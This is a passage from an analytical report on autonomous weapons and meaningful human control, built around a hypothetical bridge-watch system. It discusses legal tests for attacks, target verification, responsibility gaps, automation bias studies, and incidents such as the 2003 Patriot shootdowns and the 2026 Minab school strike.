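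The mistakes may not be independent either. A classifier might consistently mistake one model of lorry, with a crane folded over its cab, for an armoured vehicle. On most days no such lorry would appear, but if ten arrived together, the system would attack them all. The average error rate could still be 0.5 per cent. A limit on the number of attacks, after which the system must stop and wait for a person, guards against this better than a time limit does.

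Suppose the two-hour order goes wrong and the system destroys a lorry carrying flour. The commander had accepted about a one-in-twelve chance of something like this and can explain why. But nobody had considered that lorry, what it was carrying or whether anything justified hitting it. The commander controlled the risk without judging the strike itself. A shorter order would have made such a strike less likely, but still nobody would have judged it. Article 36 considers the missing judgement decisive. People who rely on limits think a low enough risk can make its absence acceptable, at least against some kinds of target.

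### Across the whole targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, objects to looking for control in a single place. Her *Autonomous weapons: operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) criticises the debate for focusing narrowly on how a person relates to the weapon. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. After comparing the phrase with what militaries do, she concludes that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

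An ordinary air strike shows why the wider view is attractive. Staff choose and approve a building as the target. Days later, a pilot bombs it through cloud, using coordinates somebody else supplied, and never sees it. The pilot exercises very little control, but several people examined the target carefully before the strike.

The Dutch government starts from a similar account and reaches the permissive conclusion that commanders can exercise meaningful control while they plan, which is known as the "wider loop" view. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) quotes the government's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets matching criteria people have set, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it begins.

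Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for a target whose existence and position people know in advance, such as the building. It does little for targets of opportunity, which appear after planning ends. They worry most about weapons that loiter among civilians, because the state still has a duty of care toward those civilians but its officers lose the means to act on it. Roff and Moyes also want human control before, during and after the fighting, but they don't accept control before or after it as a substitute for control over attacks.

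In the bridge example, the wider view correctly includes the staff who drew the boundary, the engineers who built the profile and the lawyer who read the order, but they all finish their work before the flour lorry sets off.

### In the design

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, neither of which ties control to a particular moment. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

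A decent commander would care that the wounded soldiers are leaving across the bridge, but the target profile doesn't take this into account, so the system fails the tracking condition. Having the commander watch a screen changes this only if the commander can see the stretchers and stop the attack, because then the system and the commander together would respond to the right fact.

Tracing can fail even when a person fires every shot. An operator might approve targets from software that nobody in the unit understands, much as in Roff and Moyes's example of the fire button. At the bridge, the engineer may know only the classifier and the officer only the road, but tracing requires somebody who understands enough about both to expect the flour lorry.

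The conditions are demanding and hard to turn into a test. No weapon responds to every relevant fact, so somebody has to decide how much tracking is enough. People also disagree about which moral reasons are relevant. For example, a commander who wanted everyone on the bridge killed might consider the system perfectly responsive.

Other writers turn the general idea into duties for engineers. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator "a latecomer" who can influence a weapon only if its design permits. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the operator to be able to understand what information the software uses and why it proposes a target. They consider a weapon that doesn't allow this incompatible with meaningful human control at any level. In 2019 they judged that deep neural networks mostly could not meet this requirement. Their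 standard would therefore have excluded much of the target-recognition software then available, even if a person approved each shot.

### Is software human control in advance?

If design counts as control, a weapon that follows its design may already be under human control. Tim McFarland argued this in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which publishes outside views that the ICRC doesn't necessarily share. In his view, people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks and how it responds to change, while the weapon is an inanimate object that cannot make decisions in the sense that matters. Commanders who use one are therefore choosing between a human decision made live and one made earlier and encoded in software.

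McFarland accepts that the human decision may become broader with autonomous weapons. Instead of deciding to hit a particular vehicle, as with a manual weapon, a person may decide something more like a policy and leave individual targets to software. He thinks control is meaningful if people use whatever measures will keep the operation within the commander's intent and the law, whether or not those include a person who watches and can step in. If people want someone involved for other reasons, such as the dignity of those under attack, he suggests a separate requirement.

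Some governments have taken a similar position. Taddeo and Blanchard quote Israel's 2018 statement that humans always decide and that nobody should regard such weapons as "deciding" anything.

One reader of the blog asked McFarland how programmers could control what a weapon learns after they have finished their work. He answered that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and check that every learned behaviour stayed within acceptable limits. But he left open whether they would have to anticipate each change, and whether lawyers would have to review the weapon again whenever it learned something significant. Another reader doubted that a programmer's choice of how to build software corresponds to a judgement that a particular object is a military target.

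The second reader's doubt also applies to software that does not learn. A target profile describes a category, so the programmers who wrote it have not judged the vehicle with the stretchers. People who decide in advance can weigh only what they foresee. Article 36 made much the same point in 2016, two years before McFarland's post. It argued that the law requires people to assess a specific target in the circumstances at the time, and that they give up this assessment when they program it into a machine.

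In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) make the objection more precise with a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without the order. Commanders can use this test only if they have good reason to think that the real situation resembles the one they pictured. Harpy's crew no longer have good reason to think so if the enemy can move a radar next to a school after launch.

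McFarland could reply that people can also write rules for unfamiliar situations, such as holding fire, but the software would still have to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

He is right about responsibility. Saying "the machine decided" hides the people who chose the profile and switched the system on. But his description of software as human control has the same gap as Horowitz's "human judgement", because it covers both the ten-minute order and the thirty-day one. The distinction between them must therefore come from his requirement that people show the weapon will stay within the law and the commander's intent. At the bridge, this evidence would consist largely of test results like the 0.5 per cent, and they would be reliable only if the traffic resembled the traffic in the test.

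### Who would permit the bridge order?

None of these writers discusses a case quite like the bridge, so the verdicts below are inferences from their positions. The verdicts apply to the original order, with twelve hours, no supervisor and 100 civilian lorries.

| Position | Would it permit the order? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, Roff and Moyes | No, unless the whole watch counts as one attack | A new human decision for each vehicle or column |
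| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, because it is L5 among civilians | A person who chooses each target |
| ICRC and SIPRI | Probably not | A closed road, a shorter order and a supervisor who can stop the system |
| Dutch "wider loop" | Yes, if commanders planned it properly | Careless planning |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, with this target profile | A system that responds to the wounded, and somebody who understands both road and classifier |
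| McFarland | Yes, if tests show that it would stay within the law and the commander's intent | Poor test results, or traffic unlike the test |

Only the two positions that allow people to finish deciding before any vehicle appears might permit the order. They would be easier to defend if the road stayed as it was during planning. The other positions have different requirements, but most could permit a version of the watch in which a person looks at the road again before the twelve hours end.

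Suppose the commander replaces the twelve-hour order with six consecutive two-hour orders. Each order carries about 0.08 expected wrongful attacks, so dividing the time does not by itself change the total of 0.5. Before the fourth order, the commander checks the road and learns that an aid convoy will cross in the next two hours. Its lorries make up 40 of the 100 that the commander expected that day. The commander leaves the system off for those two hours and has a pilot watch the bridge with an ordinary drone. If all the other lorries cross while the system is on, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls to 0.3.

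This arrangement would still not satisfy Article 36 if two columns arrived within two hours, and it takes a pilot away from other work. But it shows that a time limit can protect civilians both by exposing fewer of them and by giving someone a reason to check. Civilians get neither protection if the commander renews the order every two hours without checking.

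## Who decides on an attack, in law, when the machine picks the target?

A commander who replaces one twelve-hour order with six two-hour orders decides six times to switch on an autonomous weapon. If the weapon then destroys nine vehicles, a lawyer might count one attack, six or nine. The count matters because the main rules that protect civilians apply to each attack.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

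The rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and troop carriers nearly always qualify. A bridge qualifies only at certain times, and the ICRC gives the example of a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

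The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

Article 57 sets out the duties of care known as precautions. Its main paragraph applies to the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must take every practicable step to check that the target is a military objective and to limit civilian harm. People must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but no one can notice this at a bridge that no one is supervising.

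During the treaty negotiations, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could carry out these duties. The British military manual extends them down to a single soldier with any discretion over how to conduct the attack, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Most states, including Russia and Ukraine, have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not. The core of all three rules still binds them as customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as legally required. The ICRC's study of customary law includes distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets.

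### One attack or many?

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins.

If the whole watch counts as a single attack, the commander's judgement at the start covers every later engagement. This reading fits how officers plan, and some states say that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole. But it has no natural limit, so even the thirty-day order would count as one attack.

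If each engagement is a separate attack, each needs a new judgement, and nobody is there to make it when a weapon operates unsupervised at a bridge. Taken strictly, this reading rules out almost any weapon that picks its own targets.

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a middle position, in which closeness in time and space determines how much of a system's activity belongs to one attack. The institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) describes his method and gives the example of a system that fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. A lawyer could count this as one attack, four or six. At the bridge, strikes on five tanks within ten minutes would probably make up one attack, and strikes on a column six hours later another.

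The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack but says that all of them begin at activation. It argues that the law requires people to make the assessment, and they can't do so once the system is running. It also points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as soldiers lay a mine. In the bridge example, this oddly means that the attack on a tank begins while the tank is forty kilometres away and the commander doesn't know it exists.

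On the ICRC's strict reading, the commander must make sure before switching the system on that every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the watch, would be lawful. The original bridge order probably fails this test. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack, and so unlawful, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The commander at the bridge can expect this, since the chance of at least one wrongful strike in twelve hours is 39 per cent.

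### Weighing harm before the target appears

Even if the classifier never made a mistake, the commander would have to consider civilians near the real tanks. Suppose the commander expects ten enemy vehicles to arrive one at a time, at random moments, and a civilian bus is on the bridge a tenth of the time. A strike while the bus is there would kill eight passengers on average, and a strike at any other time would kill no civilians.

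| Reading | Expected civilian deaths | Advantage to weigh them against |
|---|---|---|
| The whole watch is one attack | 8 | Closing the bridge for twelve hours |
| Each engagement is an attack, judged when it happens | 0 or 8, depending on the bus | Destroying one vehicle |
| Each engagement is an attack, judged before activation (ICRC) | Up to 8, because the bus is foreseeable | Destroying one vehicle |

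A commander could well judge eight deaths acceptable for holding the crossing but excessive for hitting a single troop carrier. Treating the watch as one attack would then permit a strike that the other two readings forbid.

Averaging causes a similar problem. Before activation, the expected harm from each engagement is 0.8 deaths, but no strike has that result. A drone pilot who saw the bus couldn't justify firing because the bridge has no bus on it nine times out of ten. The commander who switches on the system doesn't see the bus, but knows that buses use the bridge. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander therefore has to stop the buses or make the system hold fire while one is crossing.

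The advantage also changes. If the reinforcements arrive in the eighth hour, destroying a lone carrier in the eleventh hour is worth much less than it would have been in the second, but the system would still attack it.

### Sari on selecting a target

Sari examines what the duty to verify a target requires when a machine does some of the selecting. "Selecting" can mean only choosing among targets that somebody has already identified, or it can also include finding and identifying possible targets. Article 57 uses the narrower sense when it requires attackers who have a choice of similar objectives to select the one that endangers civilians least.

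Sari prefers the broad sense of "select" when defining autonomous weapons. If the word meant only the final approval, a government could keep a weapon outside the definition by having someone approve the machine's proposals without checking them. People choose the categories of target in either case, so he wants governments to focus on how tasks are divided between people and the machine.

He divides verification into four tasks. Someone or something has to gather information, judge its reliability, decide whether the law permits an attack on a given kind of object, and confirm that the object about to be struck is of that kind. The fourth task is the individuation described at the start of this report.

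With Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how closely a signal must match. The munition gathers some of the information, applies that standard and confirms the individual radar. Saxon (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that the last human decision is to launch Harpy, which he distinguishes from a judgement about a target. On Sari's account, the crew have judged the category of target and left the rest of the judgement to the munition. The munition's part is fairly modest because the radar signal it detects also defines the category.

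Sari's other example is based on SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets by camera. In normal use, a person assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a similar system that searches an area for mobile air-defence launchers and artillery, then chooses among those it finds. It would recognise them by learned visual features, which are only a proxy for what makes an object a lawful target. The bridge system has the same weakness, since a lorry can also be long and hot and have something like a turret on top.

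Sari concludes that people cannot complete the duty to verify targets when they activate the weapon, because there is not yet an object to confirm. He finds support in the treaty's phrase "the objectives to be attacked" and in war crimes cases. When the Yugoslavia tribunal judged the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough.

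In Sari's view, proportionality also has to wait, because the expected harm depends on what is next to the actual target. He sees three ways to comply:

- The system can send what it detects to a person, who decides, but this slows the attack.
- The system can assess proportionality itself, but he reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the judgement.
- The system can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This demands less of the software but makes the weapon much less useful, and on a bridge that civilians use every day it might hardly ever fire.

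His most contested conclusion is that the law doesn't always require a person to verify the target. Article 57 makes people responsible, but on his reading it lets them choose the means. If a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires using that person, other things being equal. But the machine could perform all four tasks if it is reliable enough, waiting for a person would lose nearly all the military advantage, and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

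### Could people finish judging first?

The ICRC insists that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Sari replies that this view, applied consistently, would outlaw every autonomous weapon, because no person can confirm that an object is a lawful target before it has appeared. Yet the ICRC doesn't claim that all such weapons are illegal.

But the ICRC's proposed restrictions offer a way around this dilemma. Suppose soldiers close the road so thoroughly that only enemy armour can reach the bridge. The commander can then judge every object that might trigger the system, without knowing which one will. Sari describes verification as a duty to make every feasible effort, but not to guarantee the result. A commander who has closed the road may already have made that effort. Sari could answer that the duty continues until the strike, and that soldiers might still let an ambulance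 through the roadblock. That is a reason to keep checking, but it doesn't show that a machine's check satisfies the law.

Whether it does depends partly on how sure an attacker must be that the target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief. The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person, or an object normally used by civilians, as civilian. Sari thinks a system can follow this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence is below a set level.

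Whether a classifier meets these standards depends on how common the targets are. In the earlier example, when armoured vehicles were rare, only 31 per cent of the vehicles the classifier marked were armoured, which fails even Norway's standard. With the same software and threshold, the figure was more than 99 per cent when armoured vehicles made up most of the traffic, which would satisfy any of the standards. Someone who knows the traffic therefore has to set the threshold, or the system has to estimate the traffic correctly and adjust.

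Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect classifier. He told a British parliamentary committee that a machine that detects the shape of a rifle hasn't judged who is carrying it or why. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he argues that computation cannot settle proportionality, because lives and military objectives have no common measure. Sari treats the difficulty mainly as a limit of current technology, whereas Enemark thinks better technology cannot remove it. People have no common measure either, but they can explain how they weighed lives against a military objective and be held responsible for the decision.

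The disagreement makes little difference to the bridge case as it stands. The ICRC would want the civilians kept away, and Sari would want a person to assess proportionality or the system to break off the attack when a bus appears. If a future machine had proved itself on busy roads, Sari might let a commander use it there, but the ICRC would still want civilians excluded.

### Who answers for the flour lorry?

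Suppose the system destroys the lorry carrying flour and kills its driver.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the protocol, it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and switching on a weapon is such an act whether or not a person picks the target. The driver's family would still have to show that the state broke a rule, and a mistake might not break one if everyone took every feasible precaution. Compensation from the state also wouldn't establish that any individual did wrong.

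The operator who switched the system on under orders and never saw the lorry is unlikely to have committed a crime. This changes if the operator knew the order was unlawful, or saw the lorry and could have stopped the attack.

The developer may have caused the error, perhaps by training the classifier on too few lorries with cranes. But a war crime usually requires more than carelessness. The International Criminal Court can generally convict someone of assisting a war crime only if they acted for the purpose of making it easier to commit. A programmer who deliberately added civilian lorries to the target profile could face a serious case, but one who merely tested too little probably wouldn't.

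This leaves the commander, who might be liable for giving the order. The court's statute normally requires people to intend a result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Under the twelve-hour order, a commander who accepted a 39 per cent chance of a wrongful strike could deny knowing that one would happen. Under the thirty-day order, with 30 such strikes expected, that denial would be hard to believe. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient intent for attacks on civilians, so even the twelve-hour order might meet its standard. In either court, prosecutors would also have to prove that the commander directed an attack at civilians, and the defence would say that the system was aimed at tanks.

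### Why command responsibility doesn't fit

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if they knew, or in some versions should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It may seem natural to hold commanders responsible for a machine's conduct in the same way.

Command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine doesn't have, so when the system hits the flour lorry, no subordinate has committed a crime for the commander to answer for. The duty to punish makes no sense here either, because the commander can withdraw the software or demand a correction but can't put it on trial.

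The warning signs also differ. A commander who hears a soldier boast about shooting prisoners has reason to expect him to do it again. Software can handle a thousand lorries correctly and then attack the first one that carries a folded crane, with no warning in its earlier record.

Command responsibility still covers the people around the machine. If operators keep using the system against civilian traffic and their commander ignores it, the doctrine applies to the operators' crimes. A commander who learns that the system destroyed three lorries yesterday, then switches it on again unchanged, may be directly responsible for what follows.

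### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility. He held that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers can't predict what it will do and its commander doesn't control what it attacks, so blaming either would be unfair. The machine can't be held responsible either, because it can't be punished. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

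The usual reply, made in different ways by McFarland and by Hepworth and colleagues, is that people always decide to build the weapon, approve it, buy it and switch it on, so there is always somebody to investigate. But investigators may find that no one in the chain committed a crime. The engineer reported the error rate honestly, the tester used ordinary roads, the lawyer approved the weapon for supervised use, and the commander had no reason to expect cranes. Each decision may have been defensible, even though together they led to the driver's death.

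This can happen without any autonomy. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigation found that they had not meant to hit a hospital. Investigators could at least ask the crew what they saw and why they believed it was the right building. Autonomy widens this gap in accountability, because nobody at the bridge had any belief about the flour lorry for investigators to ask about.

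Sari quotes a draft that governments discussed in June 2026, which states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the machine but doesn't identify who is responsible. An army could name someone beforehand, such as an officer with a stop switch. Enemark objects that blame must also be fair. If the officer couldn't understand what the software was doing or intervene, he says, the army has only appointed a scapegoat. The actual cause, perhaps a classifier that mistakes a folded crane for a turret, would remain in use.

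## Do people who supervise a weapon actually control it?

An officer with a stop switch can fairly be blamed for the loss of the flour lorry only if the switch gave them a real chance to save it. Suppose the bridge system now has such an officer. The system marks a vehicle 500 metres away, moving at 30 kilometres an hour, and shows the officer a thermal image. It will fire unless the officer objects within a minute.

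A minute is probably enough time to judge one lorry, but if six vehicles arrive together, the officer has only ten seconds for each. The officer also needs information that the classifier didn't use. If a folded crane looks like a turret to the software, it may well look like one to a person who sees only the same thermal image. A call to the soldiers at the roadblock could settle the question. Knowing how the system fails also helps, because an officer who is aware that it confuses cranes with turrets can look for a crane. Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. If superiors complain about every tank that gets across but never about a lorry hit by mistake, the officer will probably stop objecting.

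If any one of these is missing, the veto can be useless. People may also fail to use a veto when they could because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### Two aircraft in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and a computer to classify them. It can fire automatically or only when its crew gives the order. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

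The first was a British Tornado, descending toward its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot crew saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

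The crew had about a minute to decide and very little independent information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, and nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF.

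The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The crew were free to hold fire, but they believed a missile was about to hit them. According to the board, waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

The American inquiry concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The inquiry found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

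On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded its path as a missile track. Another battery made the same mistake seconds later. These reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The published summary gives no cause for the batteries' mistakes.

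Agreement between observers is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three observers would each mistake a friendly jet for a missile once in a hundred times. If their mistakes are independent, all three would be wrong together once in a million times. But if whatever fools one also fools the others, they would all be wrong once in a hundred times, and three matching reports would be no better evidence than one.

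Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, tells the end of this story differently in *Army of None* (2018). In his account, the command centre only ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If he is right, the people involved gave up their chance to veto the launch without realising it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but fit this war poorly.

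After the shootdowns, commanders barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16*. The ban might have saved the F/A-18, if Scharre's account is correct, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because a Patriot crew had approved firing on it.

### Twenty seconds

The best-known allegation of nominal supervision concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army is said to have used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the claims of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. They also said that early in the war the army checked a sample of several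 hundred names, found the software right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved its wide use.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said army rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides agree that analysts consulted such software, but dispute whether it produced the list of targets and whether anyone properly checked the names.

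If the officers' figures are right, the check could not have done much. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking a target's sex would catch some mistakes, such as a militant's phone now carried by his wife, but would miss cases where the software had confused a man with a militant of the same name.

If 100 of 1,000 marked names are wrong and the check removes 20 of the wrong ones, 80 mistakes remain among 980 names, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 8. The figure of 20 is an assumption, and even the 10 per cent may not apply to the whole list, because the officers said the army changed the threshold for marking someone.

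### Minab

In the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, people approved the building as the target, and cruise missiles flew to it. The missiles didn't choose the target, but the case is relevant to human control because some of those people reportedly expected software to catch their mistakes.

The strike on the Iranian school took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018.

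A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited press reports that the Pentagon's own investigation had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that officers had based the coordinates on outdated intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said officials intended to withhold the full report until after the November elections at the earliest.

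The UN findings quoted in the Los Angeles Times don't mention Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the strike in March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff had relied too heavily on Maven. They said some Central Command staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it wasn't clear why. Target lists had taken hours to prepare in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took minutes.

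Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The officials don't claim Maven invented the target either. The site was already wrongly listed as a Guard facility when it entered the system. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

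CNN reported a somewhat different failure in July. Its three sources said the targeting databases did carry warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". A site with a warning could join the strike list only if a senior officer approved it, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of the same report. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

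In one account, staff wrongly assumed that software would warn them, while in the other, commanders received software warnings and went ahead anyway. Both could be true, since the warnings were in the intelligence databases and the staff were using Maven. But the two problems need different remedies. Training staff not to trust Maven would do little to stop a commander who sees a warning and overrides it.

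The warnings may also have been less useful than they sound. Many records on the list were more than ten years old, according to CNN's sources, so a warning about age would not have distinguished the school from a bunker, and someone still had to look at a recent picture. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one. No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site, though the officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

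Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. This second check is useful as long as staff still do their own.

### How often people give way

Real cases show that supervision can fail, but they don't show how often people defer to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured this deference among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, much as the Patriot crews did.

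After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten pictures of partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with ten seconds for each at first and seven later. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

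People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. With other factors held constant, it was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who learn a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

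These percentages understate how often people changed their answers when the adviser disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was wrong about half the time, so it should have contradicted a person's first answer in about half the rounds. If nobody changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, an overall rate of 25 per cent means people changed their answers in about half of all disagreements.

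But the adviser could be right, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The 16 per cent might reflect better judgement or just stubbornness. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice more accurately, which suggests better judgement. However, only 25 participants were at the top of the scale, having answered both knowledge questions correctly, and the researchers didn't assign anyone's background at random.

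People deferred to human advisers too. A human analyst described as thoroughly tested changed more minds than an algorithm described the same way, but when both were described as still in testing, the algorithm was more persuasive. So a second human reviewer may not solve the problem if that person also defers to whoever looked first.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed participants images marked as civilians or enemies, then asked them to classify one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave them randomly generated advice. When the advice contradicted their judgement, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

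Neither experiment used trained targeting staff, and nobody's life was at risk. Soldiers might be more careful, or they might be more used to obeying the system, as the Patriot crews were. Still, the experiments show that asking for a person's approval doesn't guarantee an independent judgement, even when that person is free to refuse.

### People alone also make mistakes

Supervision should be compared with how people perform without autonomous machines, which is often badly. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past a pair of helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, decided they were Iraqi, and shot them down. The helicopters were American Black Hawks, and 26 people died (GAO, 1997). In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a car for hours before a strike that killed ten civilians. The crew had far more time than the Tornado's attackers, but had misread what they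 saw from the start.

People supervising a weapon sometimes make mistakes even when its data is correct. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told their captain that it was descending toward them.

That is a strong argument against assuming that human judgement is safer, but a weaker one for letting Aegis decide, because recording altitude correctly is much easier than working out whether an aircraft is hostile. To know whether a machine should replace a person, an army would need to test people, machines and the two together on the same objects. Testing them together matters because, as Holbrook's results show, a person with a bad adviser can do worse than either the person alone or a good machine.

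In some defensive situations, such as when a missile is seconds from a ship, a person cannot be the last check. Fourteen months before the *Vincennes* disaster, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx gun was on standby and had no chance of stopping them, though it might have failed even in automatic mode because the ship's superstructure blocked part of its view.

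Patriot's record against the nine Iraqi missiles is better evidence that automated defence can work, but the system also killed three friendly airmen in the same weeks. Few other things follow the path of a ballistic missile, whereas the profile for anti-radiation missiles also fitted a jet coming in to land. Automation is easiest to justify when time is very short and almost nothing harmless resembles the target. If time is short but harmless objects do resemble the target, a faster machine will also make mistakes faster than anyone can correct them.

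### What the officer at the bridge adds

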